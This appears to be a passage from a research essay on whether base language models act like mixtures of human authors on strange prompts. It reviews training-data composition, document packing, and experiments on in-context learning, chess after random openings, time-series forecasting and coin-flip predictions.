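Machine translation matters more outside English. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from web crawls of 2017 to 2020 and grouped those that were translations of one another. They reasoned that a sentence found in many languages was probably translated by cheap software. In support of this, translations in groups of eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than those in pairs.

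Of the translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. Only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation. The researchers concluded that in languages with little online text, machine translations are a large fraction of what is available. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the use of software from the quality of the translations and the number of languages they appeared in, without tracing individual pages. Still, it suggests that a model of such a language has learned many of its phrases from translation programs.

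Since then, language models have become a major source of web text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection software on 5.1 million pages and corrected for its errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The figure doesn't measure the share of training tokens, because it includes pages that a model only partly edited and because developers filter pages before training. Text from simpler programs also ends up in training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found one page of it in FineWeb, a public training dataset.

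Developers also commission such text. For the model Trinity Large, a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A language model produced about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web material. The developers prepared training mixes of 10 and 20 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic text went into the larger mix, it made up about two-fifths of it. The model wrote the rephrased sentences, though they may preserve the original writers' facts and opinions.

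*Motif 3* (2026) describes another recent model whose training data includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs and instruction-like material. Such data makes it harder to distinguish base models from post-trained ones. If a base model trained on it responds to a strange prompt in the voice of a helpful assistant, the model may just be continuing a familiar kind of training document.

### What developers keep

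A raw web crawl contains stranger text than what a model is eventually trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the filtering in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded spam, text in languages other than English, and documents with too many symbols, too few letters or too much internal repetition. Of the 38.8 billion documents left, 67% were exact duplicates. After removing these and near-duplicates, the developers deleted long passages that recurred across the collection, such as page headers and footers, which removed another 14% of the text.

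The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs that software converted to text, and 6.9% from program code. Much of the rest comes from mathematical web pages. The share of code varies between recent models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives 12.0% for the first training stage of SmolLM3 and 6.1% for that of Marin, compared with none for C4.

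The share of code in training data is a poor measure of how much of that data no person wrote, because programmers write code with their own aims and habits. But code collections also contain files that are mostly data. The longest document Elazar and colleagues found in The Stack, a code collection, was a data file of 26 million tokens.

The Olmo 3 figures also show that a source's prior weight depends on developers' choices as well as on how much people write. Code made up 1.5% of the available pool but 6.9% of the final mix, because the developers repeated it and used only part of the web text. Their filters reduced the weight of symbol-heavy and repetitive material. Because developers select and reweight the sources in the author mixture, two models trained on the same crawl can start with quite different weights.

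### Unrelated documents in one window

Training data also contains sharp changes of subject because of how developers feed it to the network. A network trains on windows of fixed length, but documents vary in length, so developers usually use document packing. They join documents end to end, with a special separator token between them, and cut the result into windows. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the windows are 4,096 tokens long.

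The documents in Olmo 3's filtered web pool average about 840 tokens. If those in OPEN-1B are similar, each window covers about five documents' worth of text, and the 450 billion training tokens contain over 500 million joins between documents that may be unrelated.

In OPEN-1B, attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier tokens, extends across the joins, so the model can use the tax form when predicting the love letter. If the order is random, the tax form carries no information about what follows, and the model does best to ignore it once the separator appears. In the mixture picture, the separator resets the weights on the authors to their values before the prompt.

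Packing therefore teaches the model specifically that anything can follow a separator. When no separator appears, the earlier and later text belong to the same document, so training encourages the model to infer one source that accounts for both. A prompt in which a tax form turns into a love letter with no separator is still unusual. Its closest precedents are ordinary web pages, where an article may run straight into a cookie notice or a reader's comment.

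Some developers mask attention across the joins, so that the model attends only to the current document. The Korean open model KORMo was trained this way after a comparison in which the mask raised the average test score from 43.38% to 44.48% (*KORMo*, 2025). *LLaDA2.0* (2025) also describes using a mask, though its model fills in missing tokens throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes an exception, which lets attention pass between documents in different languages so that the model can learn correspondences between them.

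There is no settled convention. The Trillion developers call masking typical, while the KORMo developers call unrestricted attention the standard method. An efficient version of the mask slowed training by only 4% in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024).

The mask also makes little difference to how well a model predicts ordinary text. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) compares two base models, one with the mask and one without, on test passages that each came from one document. The mask lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 9.64 to 9.53. That is a drop of about 0.01 in the loss per token, roughly the amount the unused token adds in Greenblatt's example.

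Models trained with and without the mask should differ more on a prompt that contains a separator in the middle. A model without the mask has had millions of such sequences in its training data and should mostly ignore what comes before the separator. A model with the mask never had to predict a token while attending to text from another document, so it was not trained to handle such a prompt. Anyone who tests prompts that mix clashing genres therefore needs to know how the developers packed the data.

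### Strings that acquire a source

A prompt that no person would have written can also acquire a plausible human source later. Suppose that in 2022 a search algorithm finds a string of word fragments that makes a model misbehave. The researchers print the string in an appendix, a blogger quotes it, and a later crawl collects both pages. For a model trained on that crawl, someone writing about language models is a plausible source of the string.

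Even a single printing of a string in the training text would determine how an ideal mixture continues it. In the earlier gibberish example, a noise program with a prior of one in a million produced a ten-token string with a probability of about 10<sup>−47</sup>, for a combined weight of 10<sup>−53</sup>. A source that quotes the training text, starting at a random point among ten trillion tokens, would produce the printed string with a probability of about 10<sup>−13</sup>. With the same prior, its weight would be 10<sup>−19</sup>, which is 10<sup>34</sup> times as large. The mixture should then continue with whatever followed the string in the appendix, such as a closing quotation mark or the next row of a table.

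A real network may learn much less from one printing, since a string this rare hardly affects the average loss. The printed string may also have different tokens, because the paper prints characters and a tokenizer may split them differently. Converting a PDF to text can also lose or alter symbols.

The closest evidence on whether published test material gets into training data comes from benchmark questions. Elazar and colleagues searched four collections for the test items of 82 benchmarks, and counted an item as present if all the parts of its input occurred in one document. RedPajama contained every item of COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, but 67 of the 82 benchmarks were not found in any of the four collections. Dodge and colleagues took phrases from benchmark files that were freely available on the code-sharing site GitHub, looked for them in the unfiltered web crawl behind C4,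 and found no case where the questions came with their answers. Material put online can therefore enter the training data, but it does not always do so.

It is a conjecture that glitch tokens and computer-searched strings get from paper appendices into training data and then change a model's behaviour. The audits searched for benchmark items, not these strings. The timing makes it possible, since the web crawls and academic PDFs used to train Olmo 3 run to December 2024 and could include papers on both subjects. Newly made strings are a safer test of a recent model than famous ones, because a model may respond sensibly to a famous string only because it was trained on papers about it.

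### How little machine text is enough

A mixture of human authors alone does not accurately describe these collections. Defenders of this picture can reply that people still wrote most of the words, at least in a collection like Olmo 3's, so leaving out the rest does little harm. That is probably true for ordinary prompts.

A source that appears in the training data even once can outweigh every human author if it fits a strange prompt much better than they do. In the gibberish example, the noise program remained the best explanation after ten tokens unless its prior was below about 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup>. A single document among the 3.87 billion in the Olmo 3 mix has a share of about 2.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is about 50 billion times that threshold.

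That condition matters because the audits found only some kinds of machine text. They found settings files, error notices, phone directories and shuffled keywords, so a base model has probably seen text from the kind of source that produces settings files. They did not report pages of uniformly random tokens, and filters like Olmo 3's would remove many such pages. A model would have to infer a kind of source it had rarely or never seen to continue random tokens with more random tokens.

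Defenders of the mixture picture can also count the machine text as human, since people wrote the forum notice and programmed the phone directory. But knowing those people hardly helps to predict what comes next, as with the author who pastes in random tokens.

The counts show what was available to learn, but not what a model learned. A network can memorise 3,775 identical settings files character by character without representing the program that made them. The phone directory is harder to memorise because every page has a different number, so learning the template helps a network predict the pages. But the network could predict much of each page with a learned routine that copies the number from the top into later slots, without inferring anything about the source. The audits make the text-process prediction more plausible than the nearest-author one, but they can't rule out a routine that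 works on any text with the same pattern.

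## Small models trained on known sources and tested outside them

Andreas knew every source in his toy encyclopedia but never tested his network on text from outside them. Later experiments included inputs from outside the training sources. In several of these experiments the exact Bayesian answer is known, so the researchers could check whether the network gives it.

### Prompts made of joined examples

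Language models can often learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". This is somewhat puzzling if a language model is a mixture of human authors, because people rarely write documents like that. After a nationality, a short biography usually gives the person's occupation, not someone else's name.

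Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain in-context learning with a mixture of hidden "concepts" instead of authors. A concept might be the usual order of facts in a biography. Formally, each concept is a hidden Markov model, the kind of source Reizinger and colleagues also used. Every training document comes from one concept, so a model that predicts the documents well has to infer the concept from the opening and continue accordingly.

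A test prompt consists of *n* examples of *k* tokens each, all from the same concept θ\*, joined by a delimiter such as a line break. Each example looks normal, but the joins are very improbable under every concept in the mixture. The training data therefore includes the source of each example but not the source of the whole prompt. The joins could in principle mislead the model by favouring the wrong concept.

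Xie and colleagues prove that they don't if, for every rival concept θ,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}$$

The left side is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at the *k* tokens of an example. It measures how much evidence the example gives, on average, for the right concept over the rival. The right side is an upper bound on how much the join between two examples can favour the rival, through the delimiter and the abrupt start of the next example.

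Suppose each token provides 0.5 nats of evidence and each join between examples can cancel up to 3 nats. A five-token example provides only 2.5 nats, so the theorem guarantees nothing. An eight-token example provides 4 nats, a net gain of at least 1, so after ten examples the typical odds in favour of the right concept are at least *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to one. When the condition fails, the rival concept must predict nearly the same text as the right one. Xie and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the resulting error still shrinks as examples get longer.

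The theorem supports the nearest-author prediction for prompts that arrange familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. It assumes that the right concept is in the mixture, and that this concept gives every token some minimum probability in at least one hidden state, so it offers little support for the prediction when the pieces themselves are strange.

The theory also assumes a model that fits the training distribution perfectly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. They trained Transformers and LSTMs only on this text, so these networks are small base models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts.

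With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer Transformer gave the right answer 81% of the time and an LSTM 96%, even though the LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly worse, at 1.35 compared with the Transformer's 1.33. As in Mészáros and colleagues' tests, the architecture made a difference that we wouldn't expect if the models were exact mixtures.

In one setting the networks did better with no examples than with one or a few, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the joins between examples lowered accuracy at first because they gave the prompt an unfamiliar structure.

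In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, and when the training documents were random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts. This last test comes closest to a prompt without a plausible author, but the researchers scored only accuracy, so a wrong answer could mean either that the network continued the prompt as if it came from the nearest trained concept or that it fell back on average frequencies.

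### When a network goes beyond its sources

Five concepts are very few, and more variety in training changes the result. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on numbers instead of words. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. It had to predict each sum from the examples before it. The training set used a fixed number of weight lists, drawn at random from a bell curve.

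The trained model can be compared with two ideal predictors. The first averages only the weight lists in the training set, counting each according to how well it fits the examples so far. This is the author mixture's formula, and no other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The second allows any weights that the bell curve could produce. It is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that favours small weights, and it is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

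With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the exact Bayesian mixture of those tasks, doing very well on them and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. It then did much better than the mixture on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training would change the result by giving the transformer more sequences per task. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this pushed the transformer towards the mixture of training tasks. Above the threshold, it pushed the transformer towards ridge regression, although the mixture would have achieved a lower training loss. The transformer also beat a mixture of deliberately blurred tasks, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, so it was doing more than remembering the training tasks imprecisely.

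A network trained only on a known mixture of sources departed from that mixture's exact predictions, so a model's behaviour can count as evidence against the view that it is a mixture.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour non-Bayesian, but Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, prefer to call it Bayesian with a different prior. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on a simpler task in which each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of *D* urns. A memorizing predictor infers which of the *D* urns the balls probably came from. A generalizing predictor counts each colour, adds one to every count and uses the resulting proportions, so it works for any urn.

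In all three settings the transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other, with a fairly quick changeover. Wurgaft and colleagues model the output as a weighted average of the two. The log odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here *N* is the number of training steps and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term measures how much more complex that predictor is, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and data. The other three symbols are constants they fitted to the networks' outputs.

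A memorizing predictor needs a table of every urn, so its complexity grows with *D*. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The generalizing predictor has a higher loss, and this disadvantage accumulates with further training, so with few urns the network soon switches to memorizing. Wider networks memorized more, as if their complexity penalty were weaker. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average, with only three free constants.

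The two groups disagree about the effect of highly varied training data. Raventós and colleagues report that above the threshold, further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues find a slow drift towards memorizing in the urn task, even at high diversity. According to their formula, the time before the network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks, and could become infinite if the two predictors gave nearly the same answers. They trained on 512 urns for ten million steps to look for the switch. It's hard to distinguish a real threshold from a drift that takes longer than the training run.

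I expect a language model to generalize across human authors rather than memorize each one. At 16,384 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' basic training run contained about 7,800 sequences per task, and very few people contribute 7,800 documents to a web crawl. A network therefore probably gains more from learning how writers vary than from storing them individually. In that case, the nearest author to a strange prompt may be someone who never existed, which makes the nearest-author prediction harder to test.

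Still, the new tasks in these experiments were not very strange. They came from the same bell curve as the training tasks, so they are more like a review by an unfamiliar restaurant critic than a string of gibberish. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks and left sequences from new tasks to future work.

### A chess model after random openings

In chess, a program can easily produce stranger inputs by playing legal moves that no sensible player would choose. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on the written records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Both learned only to predict the next character, so they are base models. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

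Karvonen had the models play against Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest level, which he puts at about 1,300 on the Elo rating scale. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. In 5,000 games of each kind, counting a draw as half a win, the larger model scored 69.6% from the normal position and 16.7% after a random opening. By the usual Elo formula, the model went from about 140 points stronger than Stockfish to about 280 points weaker. That conversion is rough, because random moves can leave either side with an advantage.

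On the author-mixture view, the model predicts more terrible moves because twenty terrible moves suggest terrible players. Karvonen also considered this explanation. He had already trained a linear classifier to estimate the white player's strength from the network's internal state. On human games, it distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same method on an untrained network. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 random openings as low skill.

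He then changed the estimate directly by adding a skill vector to the network's internal state during play. This vector was the network's average internal state over 2,000 games by strong players minus its average over 2,000 games by weak players.

| Model and opening | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
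| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector restored about half of what the larger model had lost. The vector made little difference from the normal position, so its effect isn't just a general boost to chess ability. The model could apparently play much better after a random opening than it did by default.

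This is good evidence against two of the rival predictions, at least in chess. If the model had fallen back to playing like the average player, the classifier should have been less one-sided, and the skill vector should have helped about as little as it does in normal games. If the model had kept playing random moves, it should have lost almost every game.

I don't think it confirms the nearest-author prediction, though. The classifier has only two possible outputs, and a program that picks random moves is also a low-skill player. Karvonen trained the classifier on turns 25 to 35 of human games, so its output on random openings is an extrapolation. Half of the loss also remained, perhaps because the positions were unfamiliar or because the vector was a crude correction.

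A more direct test would compare the model's mistakes with those of weak human players in similar positions. Weak players make characteristic errors, such as overlooking a threat from a distant bishop, and a model imitating a weak player should make the same errors at similar rates. Karvonen measured game results, which can't distinguish human-like bad play from other bad play.

Chess is also a favourable case for the prediction. Random legal moves differ from good play in roughly the same way that weak play does, so a weak player is an obvious kind of person for the model to imitate, whereas no kind of writer is an obvious match for a string of random word fragments.

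### Falling back to the average

The main test of whether networks fall back to the average comes mostly from image recognition. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) hypothesizes that a network's predictions tend to move towards the "optimal constant solution" as inputs become less like the training data. This is the best answer the network could give without using its input. For a classifier it is the share of each label in the training data, and for a language model it would be the overall frequency of each token.

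To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a second, simple classifier for each one to distinguish its items from training items. The score is the average probability the classifier gave that a test item came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Across eight datasets and three loss functions, the networks' predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant on test sets with higher scores. For example, a digit classifier's predictions moved towards the overall label frequencies as the researchers rotated images of the digit 6 further.

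Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and typically adds constants called biases. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with the directions that the weights respond to, so the part of the signal that depends on the input shrinks from layer to layer. The biases then dominate, and Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produce something close to the optimal constant. They also proved results that support this explanation in simplified networks.

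One exception was a digit classifier given images with small changes computed to mislead it. Although these images were less like the training data, the classifier's predictions moved away from the constant, and its internal signal grew instead of shrinking. If the same happens in language models, prompts found by computer search are unlikely to show fallback.

The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its estimates drifted towards the average when the researchers blurred the pictures but rose when they added impulse noise, which scatters corrupted pixels over the image. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

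With both the speckled faces and the random chess openings, a network seems to have treated corrupted input as evidence of a human trait, age in one case and lack of skill in the other. A learned feature that responds to rough texture or to bad moves would be enough to produce this, without the network finding a nearest person. This suggests that fallback happens when a strange input activates few learned features, and that the network produces some other output when the input activates some of them strongly. Most prompts that nobody would write are made of familiar tokens, which probably activate many features.

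The measure of distance doesn't transfer well to such prompts. It describes whole sets of inputs, not single ones, and it can't go above 1. A simple classifier could separate novels from server logs about as easily as from random tokens, so the logs and the random tokens would both score near 1 even if one is much stranger to the model. Kang and colleagues point out that a distinctive subset of the training data can also score high, although the network handles it well.

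Their one text experiment is weak evidence about language models. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained text model, to classify Amazon reviews, so the network produced labels instead of text. The unfamiliar reviews were by other customers, so they were still text a human would write. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could move the predictions closer to the average.

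### What carries over to large models

Small models can refute general claims about training. Raventós and colleagues' experiment, for example, refutes the claim that a transformer trained on a mixture of sources must predict as the exact mixture would. Small models can also show that a mechanism is possible. The chess model has an estimate of human skill that still affects its play after a random opening.

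These experiments don't show at what point a large language model would change its behaviour. In regression, the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each task. A penalty on large parameters lowered it, and extra layers raised it in small networks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to divide web text into tasks. So even if we knew the threshold, we couldn't tell whether a model was above or below it.

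The toy mixtures also contain far fewer kinds of sources than web text. The chess model trained only on human games and the regression networks only on weighted sums, so they had no noise source in training from which they could infer a prompt came. Web text includes plenty of machine output, so a toy network's failure to continue a prompt as a machine would is little evidence about models trained on the web.

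Adding games of random moves to the chess model's training data would test this with little compute. Suppose a weak player gives each random move, on average, a third of the probability that a random-move program gives it. After 20 such moves, the evidence favours the program by 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion to one, so an exact mixture should identify the program even if the program produced only one training game in a million. If random games made up 1% of the data, a real network would have 160,000 of them to learn from. If the retrained model continued random openings with random moves, the text-process prediction would pass a fair test. If it kept playing like a weak human, the mixture would be a poor description of what it had learned.

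## Pretrained models given numbers, signals and random tokens

Researchers have also tested large language models, whose training text includes machine output, on random tokens, digits from physical systems, coin flips and sound recordings. No author's opinions or style determine what comes next in this input, but there is still a best prediction, which researchers can compute if they generated the data.

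Both the text-process account and the learned-routine account can explain why the models often get close to that prediction. A model may have identified the source as a random generator or a weather station, or it may only have copied and counted.

### Random tokens shown twice

The simplest test repeats a meaningless string. A researcher draws, say, 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and gives the model the same 50 tokens twice in a row. No predictor can do better on average than a uniform guess on the first copy, but a model can predict the second by looking back at the first. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which the string "Category 40 ids node struction" appears early in the prompt. When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, the most probable next token is "struction".

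*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes this to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The paper defines induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated random sequences.

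*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the lookup takes two layers. Suppose the text is A B C A B. An attention head in the first layer copies the identity of each token into the next position, so C's position holds a record of B. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position with the matching record and raises the probability of C. A single layer can't do this because C's position initially holds nothing that connects it to B.

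*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that removed induction heads from three models, apparently base versions. The models had learned to predict synthetic token sequences from the prompt alone. After the removal, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

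In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words by meaning. Copying nonsense depends on the token-level heads. When the researchers disabled those heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The full circuit is clear only in small models. In larger ones it is more complex, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the principle of matching and retrieving stays the same.

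This mechanism is the best-documented learned routine, and it doesn't use information about who wrote the text. But the test is weaker evidence against source inference than it seems, because an exact mixture would also copy almost all of the second half. Suppose the mixture contains a noise program and a program that at some point jumps back to one of the 50 earlier positions and repeats from there. The repeating program gives the first repeated token a probability of 1/50, which is 1,000 times the noise program's. It gives each later one a probability of 1, or 50,000 times the noise program's. Even if the odds against a repeat starting at that point were a billion to one, three repeated tokens would change them to 2,500 to one in favour.

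The removal experiments don't settle the question either, because any method of predicting the second copy has to use the first. A model that had inferred a repeating source would still need heads that attend to the first copy.

### Series of digits

Continuing numerical data seems to require more than the narrow skill of copying exact tokens. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote time series as text and had base models continue them. They dropped the decimal points and put a comma between time steps. For GPT-3 they also put spaces between the digits, because its tokenizer would otherwise split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. They took the median of 20 continuations as the forecast. With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, this method had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three benchmark collections, compared with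 forecasting methods trained on the series in question.

Some of those series are well known, so the models may have seen them in training. Gruver and colleagues report that the method also did well on data that could not have been in the training text.

They attribute the success to a preference for simple continuations. In one test, they added noise to the function *x* + cos *x* and used a program to find formulas of varying complexity that fitted the first 70% of the points. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced accuracy against complexity. A Solomonoff-style mixture, which gives simpler sources more weight, would do the same. But much simpler mechanisms can predict many common patterns. For example, an induction head is enough to predict 1.0 after 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6.

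The chat versions of LLaMA-2 forecast much worse than the base versions. GPT-4, also post-trained, did worse than GPT-3, though partly because of its tokenizer. GPT-4 also had trouble naming the source of a series. Given the code for several functions and the output of one, it picked the right function more often than chance when it reasoned step by step, but it was better at continuing the numbers. This is only weak evidence that models continue a series without inferring its source, since a model might use an inference it can't put into words.

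In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model series they had generated themselves, because real series have no known right answer. Some were Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They drew the transition probabilities for four states at random, wrote each state as a digit and added no instructions. Across ten such chains, the model's probabilities got steadily closer to the true ones as the series grew longer. Memorization can't explain this, because a thousand three-digit numbers can form 10<sup>3000</sup> different series and the training text had about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens.

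The error fell along a curve similar to that of a bigram model, which just counts how often each state has followed each other state. Inferring the source gives almost the same predictions as counting here, so accuracy scores can't, in practice, distinguish the two. For example, if state 2 has occurred 200 times and state 3 has followed it 120 times, counting predicts 60%. A Bayesian who starts by considering every possible chain equally likely adds one to each of the four counts and predicts 121/204, or 59.3%.

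The other main test used the logistic map, a formula for population growth that behaves chaotically:

$$x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Liu and colleagues added a little noise to *x* at each step before applying the formula. The map scales that noise by its slope, 3.9(1 − 2*x*), which is zero at *x* = 0.5 and about 3.1 at *x* = 0.1. To predict well, the model therefore has to be confident at some values and uncertain at others, and its predictions followed both this pattern and the average.

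The model may not have found the equation, though it appears to have. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) shows that a much cruder method can produce similar improvement with longer input. The method finds the earlier stretch of the series most like the last few values and copies what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, it beat several large networks built for forecasting. Its error also falls as a power of the series' length, as Liu and colleagues found for the language model.

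The reason is geometric. If *L* past points spread over a shape of dimension *d*, neighbouring points are roughly *L*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> apart, so the best match gets closer as the series grows. In two dimensions, halving the gap takes four times as many points. Zhang and Gilpin tested forecasting networks rather than language models, and they suggest only by analogy that induction heads do this matching in LLaMA. Still, the power law is weak evidence of a learned equation.

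### Coin flips

Coin flips have the simplest possible source. If every bias is equally likely at first, then after *k* heads in *n* flips the probability of heads is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared base and post-trained models against this rule. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads when asked to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The author mixture explains this naturally, because it makes the prediction depend on how people write about coins, and they probably write "heads" more often. Some of the tokenizers also have no single token for "tails".

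The researchers then added a sentence saying that the speaker's coins land on heads a stated percentage of the time. The base models mostly ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. The post-trained models did slightly better, especially when the percentage was 0 or 100. Including the results of actual flips in the prompt had far more effect. Three flips helped a lot, though even 100 did not bring the models all the way to the true bias.

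This is hard to explain by source inference. A sentence stating the coin's bias is much better evidence about the coin than three flips, and a writer who has just called a coin heavily biased towards tails will usually report tails next. A routine that counts outcomes would ignore the sentence because it contains none.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how the models revise their predictions by showing them 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 of one that lands heads 25% of the time. A Bayesian who assumes a single fixed coin keeps running totals of heads and tails. Multiplying both totals by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new flip fitted the models' predictions better than keeping the full totals (γ = 1). The latest flip then eventually makes up a share 1 − γ of the evidence.

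| Model | γ, base | Weight of latest flip | γ, post-trained | Weight of latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.91 | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training generally makes models more forgetful, but Mistral went the other way.

Forgetting can be rational if the source might change, as it did in this test. A Bayesian who allowed for a switch of coins would also give less weight to earlier flips. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) similarly argues that the errors come mainly from wrong assumptions about the source, not from faulty updating.

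Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, drew a more negative conclusion, that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, from a test that doesn't depend on the prior. If someone believes that every flip comes from the same coin with a fixed bias, the order of the flips doesn't matter, so their average prediction for the next flip must equal their average prediction for a much later flip. They gave models 50 flips and had them generate more. Over 25 new flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, failures were more frequent among both the base models (Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3) and the post-trained GPT-3.5.

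Failing the test shows only that the model does not treat the flips as coming from one fixed coin. People who make up coin flips tend to avoid long runs, so order matters in their sequences, and a mixture that includes such people should fail the test. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that a model can break the rule about order and still have a total loss close to that of the Bayesian ideal.

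Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine post-trained models with 8 to 397 billion parameters in *Same Answer, Different Future*, and their result is harder to explain away. They measured how much weight a model gives to the flips already in its prompt by adding new flips and seeing how far its prediction moved. A Bayesian would give 64 earlier flips the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists them or only gives the totals. These models gave a list of 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 new ones, and a summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, and so wrote the counts down, the weight rose to between 58 and 67 new flips for both lists and summaries.

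Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the answer each time from whatever text they attend to, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. The layout of the flips then affects the predictions, even though it has nothing to do with the coin. Sixteen new flips changed the next-flip predictions when they were on their own line, but Llama-3.1-8B's predictions did not change when the same flips continued the old line.

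The two sets of numbers also imply different rates of forgetting. Gupta and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.47 to the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which would leave older flips with about five millionths of their weight after sixteen new ones. In Li and colleagues' prompts, where the new flips had their own line, 64 old flips still counted as much as 17 new ones in the same model's next-flip predictions. The rate of forgetting therefore seems to depend on the prompt, and no single belief about how quickly coins change would account for both results.

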